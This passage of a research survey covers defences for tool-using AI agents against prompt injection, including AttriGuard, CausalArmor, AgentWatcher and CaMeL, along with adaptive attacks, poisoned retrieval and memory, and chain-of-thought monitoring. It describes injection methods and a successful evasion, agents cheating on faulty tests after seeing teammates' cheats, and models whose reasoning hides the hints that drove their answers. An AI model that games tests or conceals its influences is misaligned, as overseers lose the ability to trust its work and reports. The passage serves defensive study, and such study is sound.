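- It changes direct address to the third person, so that an order to send a report becomes a description of what the text wants done.
- It weakens claims of necessity, so that a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

The main experiments left out the rewriting of necessity claims. AttriGuard compares the proposed call with the calls in the replay:

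1. If the replay doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the proposed call.
2. If the replay uses the same tool with the same arguments, the call goes ahead.
3. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still serves the user's request.

In the email example, the rewritten email would state that someone wants the passport number sent. The user asked only for a summary, so the assistant would probably not send the number in the replay, and AttriGuard would block the command. A supplier's account number should remain in the rewritten text, so AttriGuard should allow a payment that the user requested.

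After a call is blocked, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues. Calls that pass use the original text, which protects their arguments from errors in the rewriting. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini act on the rewritten text itself, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks instead of 70.6%.

MELON, an earlier guard by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), reruns the agent with the same outside text but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt. It raises an alarm if a similar tool call appears in both runs. If the assistant forwards the passport number even without the user's request, the command probably came from the inbox.

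In tests on four models, AttriGuard stopped every static attack (one with fixed wording). Defended agents completed about 3% fewer harmless tasks on average, but Llama 3.3 completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls. Defended agents also used about twice as many tokens as undefended ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard increased the average time for runs with attacks from 11 to 32 seconds.

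He and colleagues then gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker had a description of the defense and could see which calls it blocked. The other defenses in the table are PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections, and MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist them. A dash means He and colleagues didn't run that test.

| Defense | Static attacks, Gemini 2.5 | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 | Adaptive attacks, Llama 3.3 |
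|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | – | – | 24.6% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | – |

With 500 attempts per case, the attack success rate rose to 90.2% against MELON but stayed at 6.6% (4 of the 61 cases) against AttriGuard. The successful attacks on AttriGuard all tried to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had replaced the command with a mention that more detailed information was available there. Visiting the site then looked like a reasonable way to help the user, so the agent also visited it in the replay.

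### When an authorized action looks like an attack

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether guards like these can distinguish what influenced an action from what the user authorized. In their basic example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, whose account number is either in the request or in a banking tool's result. The user has authorized the same payment in both cases.

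A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the source matters. Suppose the agent makes the payment with probability 0.90 and the account number has ten digits. Without the tool result, the agent would have to guess the number and would be right once in 10 billion tries, so the tool result scores ln(10¹⁰) = 23.0 nats. If removing the request lowers the probability of the payment to 0.001, the request scores ln(0.90/0.001) = 6.8 nats. CausalArmor would flag the tool result even though the user wanted the payment. If the user had typed the number, the 23 nats would have counted toward the request.

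Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases of this kind, divided equally among sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. They used Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B to calculate a margin:

margin = effect of the user's request − effect of the outside text

A lower margin looks more like an attack. Moving the required value from the request to a legitimate tool result, without changing the action or the user's permission, lowered the margin in all 24 cases with both models. The average drop was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma.

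As a control, the researchers made the action unauthorized, for example by sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice. This lowered the margin by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, compared with the authorized action that relied on a tool. The score therefore contains information about attacks, but the harmless change had about twice as large an effect on average. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 individual cases with Llama, but only 14 of 24 with Gemma.

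Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. The table shows the share of actions that a guard would flag.

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Zero | 63% | 75% |
| Llama | Set to avoid all false alarms | 0% | 25% |
| Gemma | Zero | 73% | 92% |
| Gemma | Set to avoid all false alarms | 0% | 38% |

These cases isolate one change by design, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. A small sample of ordinary benchmark tasks, with just 29 decisions, suggests that it isn't rare. The request outweighed the outside text in 75% of privileged decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% when the agent had to look the value up.

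Ahad and colleagues didn't have the code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to test, so they reconstructed the score from the published description. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their version allowed 3.4% of attacks and completed 51.5% of harmless tasks, both somewhat worse than the original. The audit is therefore evidence about the kind of score CausalArmor uses, and only indirectly about CausalArmor itself.

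CausalArmor also responds to a flag by cleaning the text rather than blocking the action, and the cleaning is supposed to preserve facts such as Alice's account number. In a separate check of the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the defense, which added an average of about 2.4 seconds each. Ahad and colleagues showed that this caused extra work and delay, but didn't show that it made the tasks fail. Every cleaning could still lose or change something the user needs.

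### From a blocked call to a final outcome

AttriGuard should do better in such cases because it preserves the facts contained in outside text. Ahad and colleagues tested it with 240 authorized and 240 unauthorized calls, repeating each of 24 cases ten times.

| Result | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the replay made the same call | 70 | 138 |
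| Went to the language model that acts as judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones. But more than half of the unauthorized calls never reached it. Overall, AttriGuard's blocking rate was 10.8 percentage points lower for unauthorized calls than for authorized ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36.3 points lower to 14.6 points higher, so the data don't establish a difference.

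AttriGuard did much worse in these tests than against static attacks. One likely reason is that the unauthorized calls used the same tool as the authorized ones, so AttriGuard couldn't block them for using a tool that was absent from the replay. A replay can also reproduce the wrong recipient exactly, and the call then passes without review. Ahad and colleagues don't establish whether the attacker's text caused the identical calls.

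After a call is blocked, however, the agent can try again. In a live test, the researchers ran 14 ordinary tasks from start to finish, five times under each condition. Some runs contained outside text that conflicted with the user's instruction, some contained text that agreed with it, and some contained neither kind.

| Outside text | Outcome | Without AttriGuard | With AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
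| Conflicting | Unauthorized outcome | 24.3% | 2.9% |
| Conflicting | Authorized outcome achieved | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Agreeing | Authorized outcome achieved | 85.7% | 74.3% |
| None added | Authorized outcome achieved | 58.6% | 50.0% |

AttriGuard clearly reduced unauthorized outcomes in these tasks. Its effect on authorized outcomes when the outside text conflicted with the user is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −11.4 to +38.6 percentage points. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that AttriGuard would damage authorized outcomes more in these cases than when the text agreed with the user, but they found the opposite.

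The results depended heavily on what the agent did after a block. Under conflict, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It also blocked nine authorized calls, and none of those runs ended with the authorized outcome.

The live test also exposed a bug. If every result AttriGuard had just returned was empty, it could let the next batch of tool calls through unchecked. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which had the unauthorized effect. Only two defended runs ended in an unauthorized outcome, so the bug may account for both. A small code change restored the check, and other versions of the software may not have the bug.

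The usual measure of task success can miss this kind of damage. In 13 of the 420 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's check even though the action the user had authorized didn't take effect. The completion rates for harmless tasks in the earlier tests could therefore overstate how well a guard preserves what the user asked for.

### Delegation and written rules

He and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets outside text decide everything. If a user says "complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file, the attacker only has to add an item. AttriGuard would correctly find that the user's request supports the action, but it can't tell whether the list is genuine. The researchers removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, some for this reason and others because the attack changed only the agent's text.

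This exclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't address the audit. A user who asks an agent to pay Alice lets the banking tool supply an account number, but not choose the recipient. He et al. explicitly cover such partial delegation, using the example of a user who wants an email sent to Alice if a webpage is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of them gets the email, but the user never allowed it to redirect the email to Carol.

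*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) relies on written rules to distinguish injected instructions from those the user's task requires. Its guard uses attention weights to find the three short stretches of outside text that the model attended to most when it proposed the action, and keeps about 200 tokens around each. A second language model then receives these passages along with the user's task, the action and the rules. Under one rule, instructions necessary for the user's task don't count as an injection.

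With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. The second model did about as well on AgentDojo when it read all the outside text, so the rules probably provided most of the protection. Tracing helped more in one test with long programs, where it reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 10% to 3%. Each check took about eight seconds, and Wang and colleagues recommend running it only for risky actions.

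The audit found that AgentWatcher distinguished authorized from unauthorized actions well when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 48 actions. These flags were arguably correct as detections of an injection, since the conflicting text was there, but they didn't show whether the agent was about to obey that text or the user.

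In a separate test on 200 inputs that contained attacks, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%. The way the researchers connected it to the agent may explain part of this drop in completed tasks. Each flag canceled the proposed call and deleted earlier tool results, which the agent might still have needed.

### Explicit permissions

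Permission systems specify in advance what each source may decide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats injection as a way for an attacker to exercise authority they don't have. On this view, filtering malicious text addresses only a symptom, but restricting authority is also incomplete if it ignores the influence of untrusted sources.

CaMeL, one such system, records where every value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. A policy might require an email's recipient to come from the user. In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped every static attack, but with Gemini 2.5 the agent completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 57.6% without a defense. Runs with attacks took an average of 165 seconds instead of 11. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule about recipients also wouldn't stop an attacker from adding a phishing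 advertisement to an email for the right person.

Rules about tools have the same kind of gap. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection as outside content meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. In one of the paper's 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites a false policy and gives the amount as $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so the attack changes only the amount and needs no extra tool. A defense that restricted tool calls by policy allowed 15.4% of such attacks, compared with 17.0% with no defense.

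To stop the inflated refund, a guard must detect that the amount came from the buyer and have a rule that only the order record may set it. Tracing can help with the detection, but the user or the operator has to supply the rule. Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by writing the rule into every request.

Some tasks require the agent to base its choice on an untrusted source. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) consider a coding agent that has to pick a software package from a public catalog. One publisher falsely states in its package description that a competing package is no longer under development, and the agent installs the publisher's package. Requiring the package name to come from the user would make the task impossible, but allowing names from the catalog would also allow the attacker's. Comparing the influence of the catalog and the user's request wouldn't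 help either, because the catalog has more influence on every such choice, whether or not its descriptions are accurate.

Louck and colleagues instead check whether a publisher is entitled to make claims about a package. They can do this from the catalog's ownership records, without determining whether the claim is true. When the check was used to decide which catalog entries to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. It doesn't catch false claims that publishers make about their own packages.

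## Can tracing expose influence that contains no instruction?

An email that gives the wrong account number for a supplier contains no command, and neither do years of slanted newsletters. Tools that look for injected instructions are little help here. One such tool, PromptLocate, is by design unable to find planted falsehoods, as Wang and colleagues point out. Attribution methods measure effects on the output, so in principle they work for any kind of text. Researchers have traced some influences that contain no instruction to a particular passage or line, but have linked others only to a set of examples or a whole conversation.

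### False statements in retrieved documents

Planted falsehoods are the easiest case to trace. AttnTrace and TracLLM found most of them in the HotpotQA test, and TracLLM also found 89% of those in NQ, another question set, according to Wang and colleagues. Both methods start from an answer that someone already suspects.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a check called TRACE that runs before the model answers. It makes use of the redundancy that defeats leave-one-out. An attacker often plants several documents that all state the same false answer, so the answer should stand out in each of them:

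1. For each retrieved document, calculate how strongly every token affects the probability of a stock opening, "Yes, the answer is:". The measure is the gradient norm.
2. Take the five most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and join neighboring tokens into phrases.
3. Keep the phrases that recur in at least four of the five documents.
4. Repeat the calculation with each phrase in place of the stock opening. Raise an alarm if the same influential tokens recur in at least three documents.

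With these settings, TRACE flagged 88% of the poisoned sets of documents and 13% of the clean ones, averaged over three models. In 81% of the poisoned sets, it also picked out at least part of the attacker's answer. If 1 set in 1,000 contained planted documents, over 99% of the alarms would be false, so Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only for a first screening.

Clean documents can also agree with each other. In 17 clean sets where at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. A single poisoned document is outside TRACE's scope because there is no recurring content to detect.

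Attribution scores can't show whether a statement is true. If the assistant copies an account number from an email into a payment form, the trace leads to that email whether or not the number is right, so someone still has to check the number with the supplier.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their written reasoning didn't mention it (recounted in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

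Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 40% to 90% across models. These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model that mentions a hint may not have relied on it. In the tests in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), models chose the hinted answer only 41 to 71% of the time.

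An operator's instructions can hide an influence without removing it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, along with a passing remark about one option, such as that people had criticized an airline's labor practices. The remark reversed 31 to 53% of the choices, depending on the model. Another language model, given the remark and the reasoning, detected the remark's influence in 16% of the reversals. When the operator told the models to focus on practical factors, the remark reversed almost as many choices, but detection fell to 5%.

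Asking models for sources isn't a reliable fix either. Gema and colleagues prompted 15 models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models, but in four of them mainly because the models tailored more answers to user messages without disclosing it.

In all these experiments, researchers can trace the effect to one segment because they planted it and compared runs with and without it. In an ordinary inbox, an investigator has to find the segment first.

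A hint can have a detectable effect on a model's reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. *Thought Branches* examined 40 multiple-choice problems in which a remark about a professor's opinion made a wrong answer more likely. For each problem, the researchers took one piece of reasoning that had led to the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first few sentences of this reasoning, and had it complete the rest 100 times.

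The model chose the wrong answer more often when given more of the old reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common in reasoning written with the hint present. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. A single remark in the prompt can therefore influence the answer through many small steps that each look unimportant when tested alone.

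### A precedent set by another agent

An agent may also treat earlier work as a precedent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automated check had labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

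When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In live teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then changed individual lines. The table combines several experiments with the same model. The "acceptance rule" is a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
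|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance rule | 6% |
| No record, only the acceptance rule | 44% |
| A cheat, with its "accepted" label and the acceptance rule | 96% |
| The same, without the label | 88% |
| The same, without the acceptance rule | 81% |
| The same, without either | 64% |
| The same, without either, plus a teammate's warning in the chat | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

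These experiments trace the behavior to particular lines and show that the lines are partly redundant. Removing the label lowered cheating by 8 percentage points and removing the rule lowered it by 15, but removing both lowered it by 32.

Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission and the code as a demonstration of a method that works. Both explanations are plausible, since many agents copied a cheat even without the label. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Models also differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

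In an experiment that recorded this, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so searching the context for text that resembles the output could miss the precedent.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the edits to the record, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and the other cheating neighbors began cheating on their own. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

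### When no single example matters

Some influences don't come from any single segment of the context. Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave models difficult questions with five possible answers, preceded by solved examples. In the slanted version, the correct answer was in the same position in every example. The reasoning in the examples was the same in both versions and never named a position. The slant changed 10 to 34% of the answers, but for six of the seven models, the monitor noticed its influence in only about 5% of those cases.

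Each example is a correct solution, and the slant appears only in the set as a whole. The experiment shows that the arrangement of the examples matters, but it doesn't trace the effect to any single example.

Even when each segment has a separate effect, that effect may be too small to find. Suppose 50 newsletters each add 0.1 nats to the log-probability of a slanted phrase in the assistant's summary. Together they add 5 nats, which makes the phrase e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely and could raise its probability from 0.005 to 0.74. Deleting one newsletter lowers the probability only to 0.67.

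If the investigator can only count how often the phrase appears, it takes about 330 runs of each version for this difference to reach two standard errors. Testing all 50 newsletters this way would take nearly 17,000 runs. Reading the probabilities directly avoids the sampling noise, but deletion has side effects of its own, such as moving the later text. Assume that these side effects shift the log-probability at random by about 0.2 nats per newsletter. If they are independent, they partly cancel when the investigator removes several newsletters, so the random shift grows only with the square root of the number:

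| Newsletters removed together | Drop caused by the slant | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 nats | 0.20 nats | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 3.5 |

One newsletter's effect is lost in the noise, while the effect of all 50 is fairly clear.

### Removing groups and splitting them

The natural remedy is to remove a large group first, then split it and test the parts. If one planted line caused all 5 nats, one half would score 5 and the other 0, and about six rounds of halving would isolate the line. With the newsletters, each half scores about 2.5 and each quarter about 1.25, which suggests that the influence is spread across the group. The investigator should then stop splitting once the scores approach the noise, and report the group as the cause.

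A search that always narrows to single segments would give a misleading answer. TracLLM, set to find five segments, would discard groups in every round and end with five newsletters that together account for 0.5 of the 5 nats.

Group removal works best when effects add up. Three kinds of interaction can defeat it:

- **One copy is enough.** With GPT-4.1, Vaid found that 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 86% with one and 94% with three. Going from three cheats to one therefore lowers the log-probability of cheating by only 0.09 nats, while removing all three lowers it by 2.35. A search that splits the cheats between groups can therefore miss them all.
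- **Opposing influences share a group.** In one experiment, a single unlabeled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 of 80 did so when a teammate also posted a warning. Removing the cheat and the warning together would presumably lower cheating only from 15% to the 6% seen with an empty record. The group would look minor, although the warning alone had a large effect.
- **The parts work only together.** Two solved examples may be too few to establish a pattern, so a small group may do nothing by itself even if the full set changes the answer.

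Testing each group both by removing it and by keeping it alone helps with the first problem. Regrouping the segments at random and repeating the search helps with the second. Neither is guaranteed to work, because no search can try every combination.

When the investigator suspects a particular pattern, changing the pattern is better than deleting text. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's baseline kept the examples and randomized the positions of the correct answers. This tests the pattern's effect directly and avoids most of the side effects of deletion, but it works only if the investigator has guessed the pattern.

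### How examples act inside the model

Patching can show how a set of examples works together. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) used examples of three arbitrary tokens. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The model then had to complete a new pair. On ABA prompts, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time after one example and 99% of the time after ten.

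The circuit has three stages. Abstraction heads at the third token of each example represent the tokens' roles in the pattern. At the end of the prompt, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the token that fills it. Mostly the same heads mattered with one example as with ten, but some of their effects were up to eight times as large with ten.

Wessel ran each model on ten examples and copied these heads' outputs into a run with only one example. The table gives the accuracy on ABA prompts.

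| Patch from the ten-example run | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 60% | 27% |
| All three stages | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Induction heads only | 71% | 83% | 83% |
| Induction heads only, from examples with different tokens | 54% | 83% | 56% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9% | 67% | 30% |

The comparison with random heads shows that the improvement isn't a side effect of patching in general. The examples with different tokens follow the same rule, so any gain from them must come from the rule rather than the tokens. In Llama, these examples worked as well as matching ones, and in Gemma they produced 69% of the gain that matching examples did.

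Wessel also patched Gemma when the prompt contained only the new pair, without examples. The model then tended to complete the pair by whichever rule the ten examples had followed. It did so in 56% of cases for ABA and 73% for ABB, compared with 1% and 8% without the patch.

This is good evidence that examples strengthen a shared signal near the end of the prompt. But by then the signal combines all ten examples, so patching it can't show how much each one contributed. Patching the abstraction heads for one example at a time might show this, because these heads write to each example separately. The rules were also very simple, and slanted newsletters may influence a model through other parts of it.

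### Influence that outlasts its source

An influence can continue after the text that started it is no longer in view. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

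The notes therefore accounted for little of the influence. Most of it depended on the rest of the conversation, but Vaid didn't determine which part. It could have been the teammate's cheat, the agent's own cheat, or the fact that the system had accepted one of them. An investigator could remove each of these in turn and rerun the second problem. The same approach could help explain why an agent's behavior drifts during a long conversation.

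Long-term memory makes tracing even harder. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. The agent's memory system saves this as a user preference. In later sessions the email is gone, and the saved line no longer looks like something an outsider wrote. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks.

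Yang and colleagues planted one poisoned text in each of 155 series of tasks and followed it through five memory systems, all of which were vulnerable. They compared the memory before and after the poisoned session to identify the original poisoned entries. This let them distinguish two routes by which poisoned content resurfaced later. The agent retrieves either an original entry (persistence) or a later entry that the poison has reached (propagation), for example because the agent obeyed the planted false preference and saved a record of doing so.

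Once the poison has spread to later entries, those entries and the original may each be enough to cause the behavior. To test their effect, an investigator would have to remove all of them and rerun the session.

The investigator also needs to know what the agent retrieved. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, points out that some software inserts memories into the context automatically, without a tool call. A log of the agent's tool calls then doesn't show where the text came from, unless the software also logs its own retrievals.
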